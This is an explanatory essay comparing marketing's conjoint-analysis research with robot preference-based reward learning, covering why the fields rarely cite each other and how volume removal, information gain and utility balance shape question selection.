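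Authors often cite work from their own field's venues. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, a *Marketing Science* paper from the mid-2000s, has 38 references. Eleven are to the *Journal of Marketing Research*, eight to *Marketing Science* itself and five to publications from Sawtooth Software. None is to a robotics or machine-learning venue. *APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for active reward learning, cites work from the Conference on Robot Learning, the International Conference on Robotics and Automation and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* also cites work from the International Conference on Machine Learning and the Conference on Learning Theory.

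The two groups also belonged to different departments and went to different talks, though they were sometimes physically close. Toubia and colleagues thank audiences who heard early versions of the 2004 paper at Marketing Science conferences in Germany, Canada and Maryland, marketing seminars at several universities, and an operations research seminar at MIT. None of these events seems to have been for computer scientists. One of them was the Stanford Marketing Workshop, and Bıyık and colleagues wrote their 2019 paper at Stanford, in the electrical engineering and computer science departments. Sadigh and colleagues published volume removal at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city where Toubia, Hauser and Simester had developed the polyhedral method at MIT.

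The Sawtooth Software conference is further from AI than the academic journals are. The 2007 meeting drew 180 people. Only nine of its 26 papers had a university author, and the other 17 came entirely from companies such as General Electric and Procter & Gamble. Sawtooth Software published the papers itself.

Some of this work would have interested reward-learning researchers. A team at General Electric described financial deals by about 20 attributes and surveyed the three-person committee that approved or rejected such deals. Their model predicted the committee's decisions over the following months with about 80% accuracy. Ely Dahan's talk, which the audience voted the best, started from a database of thousands of possible sets of partworths. After a respondent gave a few answers, his program used the database to remove products that were clearly not the respondent's next choice. Roboticists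 later kept large samples of possible reward weights for a similar purpose, but they also modeled response error, which Dahan's method did not. An AI researcher would have had little reason to look for either idea at a market research conference.

### Reviewers, page limits, paywalls and training

Journals and conferences usually find reviewers in their own community, so a submission about robot queries was unlikely to reach someone who knew the polyhedral method and could ask for a citation. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require reading the reviews.

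Page limits are a weaker explanation. A conference paper may be too short to discuss a distant literature, but Bıyık and colleagues included 48 references in theirs, and one more would have taken a line or two.

Paywalls explain even less. Toubia and colleagues released the 2004 paper as an MIT working paper in February 2003, and it is free in MIT's online repository. The 2007 paper by Toubia and colleagues is also free on an MIT website, and the 2017 robotics paper is in open proceedings. Researchers at large universities can usually read subscription journals anyway. A paywall could have discouraged someone from browsing marketing journals, but not from reading a paper they already knew they wanted.

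Doctoral training probably matters more, because students learn early which literature belongs to their field. Toubia was a graduate student in MIT's marketing group when the 2004 paper appeared, whereas the first author of the 2019 paper was in electrical engineering. Still, ideas could move between departments through colleagues rather than literature searches. Toubia and colleagues credit Robert Freund, an optimisation researcher at MIT, with suggesting a central part of their algorithm, the ellipsoid approximation that made it fast enough for a live survey.

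### How often AI researchers cite other fields

No large study has measured how often robotics and marketing papers cite each other, but several have examined citations between AI and neighbouring fields. Their results suggest that a gap like this one is common.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) examined citations among natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language), machine learning and computer vision between 2015 and 2024. Each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would have if authors had picked papers from the three communities without regard to field, and every pair of communities cited each other less often than expected. Since even communities that share many methods cite each other less than chance would predict, a near-absence of citations between robotics and marketing needs no unusual explanation.

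In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) analysed about 77,000 NLP papers and the 3.1 million citations in them. Computer science received 81.8% of those citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. The other 18 fields in the study, which include business and economics, together received about 4%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

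To summarise this kind of concentration in one number, Wahle and colleagues used a diversity index:

Diversity = 1 − Σ p_f²

Here p_f is the share of citations that go to field f. If we treat everything outside computer science as a single field, the change from 54% to 83% lowers the index from 0.50 to 0.28. With all 23 fields counted separately, the index for NLP's citations fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average across fields rose by 0.08. (The formula is the same as the one for the expected share of volume that a question removes, with fields in place of answers. Ecologists use it to measure the diversity of species. So even the measure of how little fields read each other has a different name in each field.)

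The share of NLP papers' citations that go to other NLP papers also rose, from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020. The 2020 figure is roughly the average rate at which the 23 fields cite themselves, but an unusually large share of NLP's remaining citations goes to the rest of computer science. The study is limited by its software, which assigns papers to fields with 86% accuracy, and by its use of citations, which are only a rough sign of influence.

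These findings apply most directly to reward models for language models. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) looked at AI conferences more widely in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, which covers 49,811 papers from ten leading venues, none devoted to robotics. Eight of the ten fields those papers cited most were in computer science. Together, the ten fields received 72% to 77% of all citations, depending on who funded the research.

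It is less clear whether AI is becoming more insular. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the mix of disciplines in AI papers' references had changed little over time. The paper suggests that once a subfield has a settled approach, some papers draw most of their references from a few core works. That could happen in reward learning, where later researchers treat two papers from 2017 as starting points. In any case, researchers in two fields can continue not to cite each other even if neither field becomes more insular.

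### Was the conjoint work too old?

The 2004 paper was 13 years old when Sadigh and colleagues published, and AI researchers tend to cite recent work. For *Citation Amnesia* (2024), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues sampled papers from a database of about 240 million and calculated the average age of the works they cited. The average was 9.44 years in NLP and 9.63 in machine learning, compared with 14.90 in history. But business papers averaged 9.84 years, almost the same as machine learning. The share of citations going to works more than ten years old had also fallen from its peak, by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning.

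Gnewuch and colleagues found that papers published at the most prestigious AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 cited work that was about five years old on average, and most often two years old. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, looked at about 300,000 preprints and found that the average age of references in AI had roughly halved, from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They attribute this to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge, and don't consider it a bias. Wahle and colleagues tested whether references look younger because there are more new papers to cite, but adjusting for the number of papers reduced the decline in NLP only from 12.8% to 10.4%.

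Age may have made the conjoint papers less visible, but it didn't rule them out, since Bıyık and colleagues cite choice theory from 1959 and 1977. *Citation Amnesia* found something similar in NLP, where papers mostly cite computer science that is 4 to 10 years old but work from other fields that is 10 to 20 years old. One likely reason is that outside work enters a field as an established classic. Luce's choice axiom was already a classic when roboticists needed it, unlike a marketing algorithm from 2004.

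### Papers that crossed over

If venue and vocabulary explain the gap, roboticists should mostly cite papers on preference questions that appeared at machine-learning conferences under machine-learning titles. The bridging papers fit this fairly well. Bıyık and colleagues cite two of them, one by Guo and Sanner and one by Viappiani and Boutilier. Both appeared at machine-learning conferences and have "query" or "queries" in their titles. Bıyık and colleagues leave out Chapelle and Harchaoui's paper, which has "conjoint analysis" in its title. They also leave out a paper by Abernethy and colleagues, a group that includes two marketing scholars. It appeared in a computing journal, *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, but its title is about consumers and questionnaires. Another omitted paper, by Pallone and colleagues, has a machine-learning title but came from an operations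 research department and circulated as a preprint.

Five papers and one reference list are a small sample, and some omissions may have other causes, such as Chapelle and Harchaoui's focus on estimation.

The papers that cite both literatures also suggest that where a researcher works matters. Several come from operations research, which is found in both business and engineering schools. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), by Vayanos and colleagues, describes itself as lying between conjoint analysis in marketing, preference elicitation in AI, and optimisation. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* appeared in the journal *Operations Research*. The two literatures also meet in product design. *Form + Function* (2019), which uses adaptive questions to learn what people find attractive in a product, cites a survey of active learning and three papers on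 polyhedral methods.

The works that roboticists did cite are the hardest evidence to explain by venue and vocabulary. Bıyık and colleagues used Krishnan's model of indifference, which appeared in a management journal, and Ben-Akiva and Lerman's textbook on travel demand. Conjoint researchers also drew on distant fields. The *Marketing Science* paper with 38 references cites three works on auctions and the winner's curse (the tendency of winning bidders to overpay), including one from the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*.

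So researchers on both sides could find distant work when their own field had no ready answer. Roboticists who wanted to model the answer "About Equal", for example, had to look elsewhere. But machine learning already seemed to offer ways to choose the next question. "Active learning" was the name of a large literature with its own surveys and textbook methods, so a roboticist could start with that familiar term and find plenty to read. Sadigh and colleagues say in their abstract that they built on label ranking, another branch of machine learning.

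## Do the fields want different things from the answers?

Researchers in the two fields do want different things from the answers, and this is the most innocent explanation for why they rarely cite each other. Authors cite the work they need, and a roboticist teaching an arm to reach past a box doesn't need a forecast of laptop-bag sales. This difference in aims is a good reason to leave out much of conjoint analysis, such as its market simulations, but not its research on choosing questions, which researchers in both fields need for much the same purpose.

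| | Conjoint analysis | Active reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Partworths across a market | One user's reward |
| Use | Forecasting demand and setting prices | Choosing how a machine behaves |
| Options | Products with a short list of attributes | Trajectories or long texts |
| Usual test | Predicting held-back choices, sometimes purchases | Closeness to simulated true weights, plus a small user study |

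### A market or one user

*Beyond Conjoint Analysis* (Netzer, Toubia and colleagues, 2008) describes the traditional aim of conjoint analysis as helping profit-maximising firms design products and predict market shares. To do this, a firm has to know how tastes vary as well as what the average buyer wants.

A company predicting how a price cut will affect its sales needs to know how preferences vary among buyers, but a robot that serves one person does not. Suppose that in one market every buyer finds two bags equally good, while in another, half the buyers prefer the first bag by 4 units of utility and half prefer the second by 4. Under the logit model, each bag gets 50% of sales in both markets. If the maker of the first bag then cuts its price enough to add 1 unit of utility, its share rises to 73% in the first market but only 52% in the second, because buyers there already have strong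 preferences.

But conjoint researchers were already moving beyond firms and markets by 2008. Netzer and colleagues cite work that used conjoint analysis to choose prostate cancer treatments based on how each patient weighed outcomes against side effects. They also discuss recommendation agents, which have almost the same task as a robot learning from its user. These agents have to learn one consumer's tastes from few questions, sometimes in real time.

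### Forecasting or optimising

Forecasters need the overall scale of the partworths because it affects the predicted shares, whereas choosing a robot's trajectory usually requires only the relative sizes of the reward weights, since doubling them all doesn't change which trajectory has the highest reward.

The robot has a different problem because it searches for the trajectory that scores highest under an imperfect estimate of reward. If 1,000 trajectories are equally good and the robot's estimate of each one's reward has an independent, normally distributed error, the robot will on average overestimate the reward of the top-scoring trajectory by 3.2 standard deviations of that error. With five trajectories, the figure is 1.2. A real robot's errors are not independent, because the same weights score every trajectory, but a wider search still gives the robot more chances to find a trajectory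 whose reward it overestimates.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) shows what can happen when a robot optimises a bad estimate. The researchers taught a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. When the arm learned only from people's demonstrations, it sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding the block. In a test where the block was closer than in training, the arm did not try to reach the goal, because going near the block would have lost more reward than reaching the goal would have gained.

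A company that uses its partworths to pick the most profitable of 1,024 possible bags is also likely to pick one whose appeal it has overestimated. But a company usually picks a product once, and managers check the result, whereas a robot may have to choose a new movement every time its surroundings change.

### Known features or learned ones

Marketers can usually list a product's attributes before they start. The list is often short, though Netzer and colleagues mention applications with as many as fifty attributes. It's much harder to list everything that makes an essay good, so researchers who train reward models for language models let a neural network learn the features.

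This difference matters less in the robotics work that most resembles conjoint analysis. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues assume that the features are known and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The four features in their driving task are the car's position in its lane, speed, heading and distance from other vehicles. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can represent curved relationships. That makes the estimation less like standard conjoint analysis, but the robot still has to choose which comparisons to show.

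### A purchase or an angle

The laptop-bag study illustrates how conjoint researchers check their estimates. Toubia and colleagues first used simulations to compare ways of choosing questions. Their polyhedral method was best, or tied for best, when respondents answered few questions, but fixed designs did better in some cases when they answered many. The researchers then tested the methods on 330 people, using the held-back questions to check what they called internal validity and the purchases to check external validity. None of the five bags on sale dominated another, so the researchers could not rule any out without knowing the buyer's tastes.

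The polyhedral method predicted better, consistent with the simulations. The best way to estimate partworths from the answers depended on how the researchers had chosen the questions, although hierarchical Bayes consistently did well.

A purchase is a limited test because each person chose only once from five bags, which gives at most 2.3 bits of information, and nobody could observe the person's true partworths.

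Robotics researchers often get around the second limit by simulating the person. In their simulations, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues gave an artificial user a set of true weights and scored the robot with Sadigh's measure, the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights. They could repeat this 100 times and measure the error precisely. But the artificial user follows the researchers' own model of human choice, so the simulations don't test whether real people follow it.

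They also ran user studies with groups of 15, 15 and 12 people. In the first, participants taught the arm both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They watched the results and significantly preferred the robot that had learned partly from comparisons. But the researchers had told them what the arm should do, so the study tested whether people could teach an assigned task, not whether the robot could learn the participants' own tastes. In the second, participants did judge which of two trajectories better fitted their preferences, but unlike the laptop-bag buyers, who took their choice home, they did not have to live with the one they picked.

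### What happens when answers have consequences

Conjoint researchers have also tried to give the survey questions themselves real consequences, an approach they call incentive alignment. The most direct way is to pick one of the respondent's answers at random and give them the option they chose. Since any answer might count, respondents have a reason to take each question seriously.

Netzer and colleagues report that incentives raised the share of correctly predicted choices from 26% to 48% in a 2005 experiment. The groups were small, averaging 27 people, and the choices were between Chinese dinners. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) lists about twenty comparisons from earlier studies. Incentives usually improved predictions, but by very different amounts, and in one study of film streaming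 the share of correct predictions went from 90% to 89%.

Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues then combined incentives with adaptive choice-based conjoint, a commercial method with several stages. The respondent first configures an ideal product and then screens similar products, stating which features are essential or unacceptable. The respondent next chooses among the remaining products in a knockout tournament and, in an optional last stage, says how likely they would be to buy some of them.

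In the pizza experiment, everyone received €15, partly as a voucher for a pizza menu and partly in cash. People who answered fixed questions with incentives made 17 choices, then picked one of 16 menus in a final task. A virtual coin toss decided whether they got that menu or their answer to one of the 17 earlier questions. In the adaptive version with incentives, they got either their final choice or the winner of the tournament. The table shows how often the estimates predicted people's final choices in this and three other experiments.

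| Product | Fixed, hypothetical | Fixed, with incentives | Adaptive, hypothetical | Adaptive, with incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza menus | Not tested | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| PlayStation bundles | Not tested | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Food processors (average of three tasks) | 23% | 32% | 38% | 46% |
| Fitness trackers | Not tested | Not tested | 36% | 45% |

The combination did best every time, but it also took the longest and cost the most. In most of the experiments, people with incentives had more screening questions, and they spent about 5% longer on each question overall.

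These results are weaker evidence about question selection than they seem. The adaptive method also adds new kinds of question and makes the interview longer, so the gain may not come from choosing better comparisons. The method also doesn't use volume removal or expected information gain to select questions.

In the experiments, which survey did better also depended on the measure of success. With pizza, the hypothetical adaptive survey predicted more individual choices than the fixed survey with incentives (33% against 22%), but its forecasts of each menu's share of choices were less accurate, with an average error of 3.5 percentage points against 2.4. With PlayStation bundles, both rankings reversed. The groups had only 79 to 95 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a company forecasting shares and an engineer designing a robot to please one person could reasonably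 prefer different methods.

### How often companies use adaptive questions

Most commercial conjoint studies don't adapt their questions. When Sawtooth Software (2022) surveyed its customers, they reported using fixed choice-based conjoint in 73% of their projects, adaptive choice-based conjoint in 14%, and the company's older adaptive program in 1%, down from 25% in 2003. Sawtooth's customers may not be typical.

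In 2019, 37% of users told Sawtooth Software that their firm had used adaptive choice-based conjoint in the past year, although it made up only 13% of projects. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues say that companies increasingly rely on adaptive designs, but the share of projects using adaptive choice-based conjoint has barely changed since 2018.

A roboticist who looked up conjoint analysis would therefore probably have found a fixed survey for forecasting demand, and could easily have concluded that the field had no useful work on choosing the next question.

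### Good decisions without precise weights

The standard methods in both fields choose questions to estimate the weights precisely, even though marketers want better forecasts and roboticists want better behaviour. *Construction of Heterogeneous Conjoint Choice Designs* describes D-efficiency as the main criterion for choice designs in marketing. In robotics, the leading criterion has been expected information gain.

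Researchers in both fields later objected that precise weights are not the goal. *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs* (Toubia and Hauser, 2007) points out that managers usually act on some function of the estimates. For example, a manager may only need to know whether buyers value a feature more than it costs.

Suppose a buyer who makes no mistakes values a lighter bag at between $0 and $80, with every value equally likely. The company plans to charge $30 extra and wants to know whether the buyer would pay. The most balanced question offers the lighter bag for $40 more, so volume removal would favour it. But if the buyer says no, the company still doesn't know whether they would pay $30. Asking about $30 gives a less even split, 62.5% to 37.5%, but either answer tells the company what it needs to know. Toubia and Hauser propose criteria that take such decisions into account.

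Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, made a similar argument about robots. Different weights can produce the same path, so questions that tell them apart may be wasted. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving task and calculated the error in each set and in the path it produced. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors took only a few distinct values.

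The angle can be misleading, as in the example of the coffee-carrying robot. Its user values a second saved as much as 10 cm of extra clearance, so prefers the slow trajectory, which takes 3 seconds longer but stays 50 cm further from obstacles.

| Learned weight on time | Learned weight on clearance | Cosine with true weights | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | Fast (wrong) |
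| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | Slow (right) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | Slow (right) |

The first two estimates have the same cosine but lead to different choices. The third has a much lower cosine but still leads to the right choice here, although a robot that ignored time would make mistakes elsewhere.

Wilde and colleagues instead measure regret, which is how much worse the robot's path is for the user than the best path. To choose a question, they consider pairs of plausible sets of weights and find the best path for each set. They then show the user the two paths for which mistaking one set of weights for the other would cause the most regret. In simulations, this approach learned the desired behaviour more efficiently than a leading method that focused on the weights.

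In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the designer decide what counts as a good estimate. The designer might care whether two reward functions rank trajectories in the same order. The robot then asks the question whose answer should leave the remaining plausible reward functions in closest agreement on that measure. Expected information gain is a special case. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over it in learning rewards that transfer to new settings. In their review of related work, they credit Wilde and colleagues with showing the problem and do not mention the marketing version, which came out 13 years before Wilde's paper.

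### Which results depend on the aim

Market simulation depends on it most. Few robots need to predict how a population will divide between products, so robotics papers can leave this work out without loss. Pricing is a less clear case. The coffee-carrying robot doesn't charge its user, but its weights imply that the user would accept 5 seconds of delay for another half-metre of clearance. This is the same calculation as willingness to pay, with time in place of money.

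Errors in that ratio therefore matter to both fields. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* gives an example in which adaptive questions that balance the options' utilities inflate the partworths of a handle and of price by 18%, but the partworth of a logo by only 13%. The handle's estimated value stays at $15 because the two errors cancel, but the logo's falls from $45 to about $43. If the features had been speed, clearance and smoothness, the robot would have got some of its trade-offs slightly wrong in the same way.

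Response error depends on the person and the question, not on how the researcher later uses the answer. A tired respondent can misjudge two bags or two trajectories. The stakes may matter more in some settings than in others. Someone who will live with a robot already has a reason to answer carefully, while a participant judging a simulated car has less reason to, so the incentive studies are more relevant to robotics experiments than to robots in people's homes.

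Variation among people matters little when a robot learns from one user and starts with no assumptions. It matters once the robot uses other people's answers as a starting point, or when one reward model has to serve many people.

The best question can depend on the aim, as the $30 example shows, but both fields can account for this by changing what they count as a good result. They still need to predict the possible answers, update the estimate after each one and compare the expected results. Toubia and colleagues had methods for this by 2007, and those methods would still have been relevant if the purpose had been steering a car instead of selling bags.

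The difference in aims therefore justifies not citing most applications of conjoint analysis, and it could fully explain why a paper on generating trajectories or learning features from text cites no conjoint work. But it doesn't justify the omission in papers whose main contribution is a rule for choosing comparisons between options with known features, such as Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 paper.

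## Could conjoint research have prevented the hard-question problem in robot reward learning?

Conjoint research contained a warning about the hard-question problem, but a roboticist searching it would more easily have found advice that made the problem worse. The problem is that volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues brought to robotics in 2017, tends to pick pairs of movements that people can barely tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues explained why in 2019 and replaced the rule. Since the 1990s, marketers had been studying how closely matched two options should be, so this is the best-documented case for judging how much harm the citation gap did.

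Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate. At first, any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Volume removal would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because either answer would rule out half the range. A user who never made mistakes could answer correctly, but the two movements would look identical to a real user.

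A question can split the range in half and still be easy to answer. If users prefer the speed closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 metres per second splits the range at 5, just as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 does, so the two questions are equally balanced for the robot. Suppose a user's ideal is 3, and utility falls by 1 for every metre per second away from it. Under the logit model, that user picks 2 over 8 about 98% of the time, but picks 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time.

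### Why identical options get the top score

In the extreme case, the robot shows the same trajectory K times and asks the user to pick one. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question scores higher on volume removal. The expected removal is 1 − Σp_j², where p_j is the predicted probability of answer j, and the proof takes four steps:

1. The probabilities add up to 1, so Σ(p_j − 1/K)² = Σp_j² − 1/K.
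2. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so Σp_j² is at least 1/K.
3. The expected removal is therefore at most 1 − 1/K.
4. Under the logit model, a person choosing among K identical trajectories picks each with probability 1/K, whatever their reward weights. The expected removal is then exactly 1 − 1/K.

(The proof in the paper squares the probabilities before averaging over the weights, while the algorithm averages first. Identical options reach the maximum either way.)

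The problem arises when researchers combine a model of noisy answers with a measure of removed volume that they calculate before rescaling the probabilities to total 1. When a user picks at random between two identical trajectories, the update multiplies the probability of every weight vector by 0.5. This counts as removing half of the volume, but rescaling restores the distribution that the robot started with. If answers contained no errors, this could not happen, because an answer would remove only the weights that contradicted it.

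### A weight of +2 or −2

Suppose trajectories have a single feature, whose reward weight is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The robot can offer two trajectories that differ on this feature by any amount.

| Difference between the options | Chance of a wrong answer | Expected volume removed | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No wrong answer exists | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.50 | 0.007 bits |
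| 0.5 | 27% | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| 1 | 12% | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| 2 | 2% | 0.50 | 0.87 bits |

Volume removal gives every row the same score, because the robot predicts a 50/50 split in all of them. A user with a weight of +2 picks the first option as often as a user with a weight of −2 picks the second.

The tie lasts only until the first answer. If the robot offers options one unit apart and the user picks the first, the probability that the weight is +2 rises to 88%. If the robot then asked the same question again, the predicted split would be 79/21 and the expected removal only 0.33, although the answer would still provide 0.21 bits. Identical options still score 0.50, so volume removal now ranks a useless question above every useful one.

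A robot learning several weights can usually find other balanced questions by trading one feature against another. Those trade-offs stop being balanced when the robot's estimates change, but two nearly identical trajectories are balanced whatever the robot has learned. This probably explains why such pairs kept appearing in practice.

Volume removal had nonetheless worked reasonably well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search's failure to find the highest-scoring question, which would have compared identical trajectories and taught the robot nothing. Because the score has many local peaks, the search often stopped at a question that scored slightly lower but that the robot could learn from.

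Their remedy was to score questions by expected information gain, which subtracts the user's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. A question comparing identical trajectories then scores zero, the lowest possible, and the calculation takes about as long as before. Choosing one question at a time also keeps a guarantee like the one for volume removal. If the robot picks from a finite list and sampling errors are negligible, it will gain at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence of questions by asking three times as many.

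They also gave the robot a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, for example for the user's time, and the robot subtracts it from the expected information gain. If even the best question has a negative net value, the robot stops. In the example, if the designer offers only options one unit apart and sets the penalty at 0.3 bits, the robot asks one question, with an expected gain of 0.47 bits, and then stops because a second would add only 0.21.

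### What the tests found

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks. One was an abstract system with six state variables and three controls. In the other three, a car drove near another vehicle, a machine tossed a capsule into baskets, and a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base, reached past obstacles. For each task they generated 500,000 candidate questions from random movements, then had 100 simulated users with random reward weights answer the selected ones. Selecting questions by information gain made learning the weights faster on all four tasks. The table shows the average number of wrong answers per simulated user.

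| Task | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract system | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Reaching | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Information gain was only slightly better on this measure than picking questions at random, so volume removal seems to have caused more mistakes than random selection.

Adding an "About Equal" answer partly repaired volume removal, and the average number of wrong answers fell to between 2.0 and 2.8. In the two-weight example, the useful question now scores only slightly higher than one with identical options. If users cannot notice a difference in reward smaller than 1, options one unit apart remove an expected 0.648 of the volume, and identical options remove 0.642.

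The simulated users followed the logit model, so they erred more often when options were close. Information gain uses the same model to avoid close options, which gave it an advantage in these simulations it might not have with real people. The user study is therefore better evidence. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing tasks, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced each question.

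After every question, participants rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart, significantly more than information gain did in the driving and tossing tasks. At the end of those two tasks, participants compared two trajectories, one based on the weights learned with each rule, and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The groups were small, but their reports of indistinguishable options agree with the theorem.

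### What marketers knew about balance

Before the mid-1990s, researchers usually designed choice questionnaires as if every partworth were zero. Under that assumption every question is perfectly balanced, so balance cannot affect the design. Huber and Zwerina (1996) showed in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* that even a rough guess at the partworths leads to better questionnaires. If one bag is both lighter and cheaper than another, nearly everyone will pick it. Swapping the two prices turns the question into a trade-off between weight and money.

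Huber and Zwerina rearranged the attribute levels in five questionnaires this way and found that the new versions needed 10% to 50% fewer respondents for the same precision. The gains were smaller but still substantial when the initial guesses were badly wrong.

From the title of Huber and Zwerina's paper alone, a roboticist would have concluded that volume removal was on the right track. But Huber and Zwerina treated balance as one of four principles to be traded off against each other. The others are orthogonality, level balance (each level appears equally often) and minimal overlap (the options in a question share as few levels as possible). A question that offers two identical bags violates minimal overlap because the bags share every level.

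Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, dropped the idea that options should be as balanced as possible. She derived D-optimal designs that use one attribute to move the choice probabilities to their best values. Price is a natural candidate because a researcher can set it to almost any amount.

For questions with two options, the best probabilities follow from Fisher information. Suppose there are K weights to estimate. The other attributes take opposite levels in the two options, and the researcher adjusts the price until the options differ in utility by z. If p is the probability of choosing the better option, the determinant of the information matrix is proportional to

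z² × [p(1 − p)]^K

The second factor is largest when the options are equally good, but the first is then zero. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the compromise:

z(2p − 1) = 2/K

The best split is 82/18 with two weights, 74/26 with four and 67/33 with eight. The z² factor appears because perfectly balanced questions give no information about the overall scale of the weights, since doubling every weight leaves two equally good options equally good. As the number of weights grows, the scale becomes a smaller part of what the researcher is estimating, so the best split moves towards 50/50.

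These percentages describe one person whose weights the researcher has guessed correctly. A robot that doesn't yet know its user could still predict a 50/50 split, for example if half of the plausible users would pick the first trajectory 82% of the time and the other half would pick the second 82% of the time. Each user would still have a fairly clear preference. Volume removal scores only the robot's prediction, while the marketing result concerns how sure the person answering would be.

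The most direct warning was in the technical appendix to John Hauser and Olivier Toubia's 2005 paper, *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*. The paper mainly concerns ratings, but the appendix also works out the best question for a choice between two options. Hauser and Toubia measure information by the sum of the squared feature differences, multiplied by p(1 − p), and look for points where changing a feature no longer increases the total. One such point is a choice between two identical options, which they dismiss as a "trivial solution". They show that every other solution requires some imbalance in utility.

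Hauser and Toubia had therefore come across the same degenerate question, one with identical options, 14 years before Bıyık and colleagues. It was harmless for them because Fisher information gives such a question a score of zero, whereas volume removal gives it the highest score.

The appendix also proves that the best questions become more balanced as people's answers become more accurate. With one feature and a weight of 2, the most informative options are 1.2 units apart. Doubling the weight to 4, which is equivalent to halving the error under the logit model, reduces the best distance to 0.6. The distance approaches zero as the error does. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second is therefore a sensible question only for a user who never makes mistakes.

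### The bias in balanced ratings

The 2005 paper's main finding concerned a different problem with balance and would have been easy to misapply to robots. Hauser and Toubia studied the ratings people give in Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, the commercial program from the laptop-bag study. The program picks pairs whose estimated utilities are as close as possible. Because these estimates contain errors from earlier answers, it tends to pick pairs that only look balanced.

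Suppose a buyer's partworths are 30 for a handle and 20 for a logo. The program first asks how much more the buyer values the handle. The correct answer is 10, but response error adds or subtracts 20 with equal probability. The program then asks about whichever feature now looks less valuable, since that question seems more balanced. Assume the buyer answers this second question correctly.

- If the first answer is 30, the logo looks less valuable. The buyer rates it at 20, and the program puts the handle at 20 + 30 = 50.
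- If the first answer is −10, the handle looks less valuable. The buyer rates it at 30, and the program puts the logo at 30 + 10 = 40.

The average estimate is 40 instead of 30 for the handle and 30 instead of 20 for the logo, so the smaller partworth is inflated by a larger percentage. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. In their simulations, the bias disappeared when they kept the same questions but drew new response errors, which supports their explanation.

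They also looked for the effect in the laptop-bag data. On average, partworths were 42% larger among the 80 people who answered the program's adaptive questions than among the 88 who answered fixed ones. The averages printed in the paper give about 40%, and the difference seems to come from the holder for an electronic organiser, whose partworth is −2.6 in the paper and 2.6 in the appendix. The estimated value of a handle was $28 in the adaptive group and $16 in the fixed group, so a company considering a $20 handle would have reached opposite decisions depending on which group it relied on.

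Endogeneity, the dependence of later questions on earlier errors, probably accounts for only part of this gap. In simulations, the bias was about 12% to 18%. The two groups also contained different people. Other researchers had also suggested that respondents exaggerate their ratings when two products are nearly equal, to use more of the scale.

Hauser and Toubia did not extend their criticism to choice questions. They recommended them to researchers who wanted challenging comparisons, and they tested the polyhedral method for choice-based conjoint on 200 simulated respondents. The method's errors did not differ significantly from those of fixed questions at any partworth size, and its questions were about 3% more efficient. Robots that ask users to pick a trajectory are also asking choice questions.

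Two years later, Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, questioned whether the bias mattered even for adaptive ratings. They relied on the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information the data contain about the partworths is in the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers given those partworths. The program chooses its next question based on the earlier answers. Once those answers are known, the probability that it asks a particular question does not depend on the buyer's true partworths. That probability therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the analyst can ignore how the program chose its questions, as long as the analysis includes every answer that influenced the choice.

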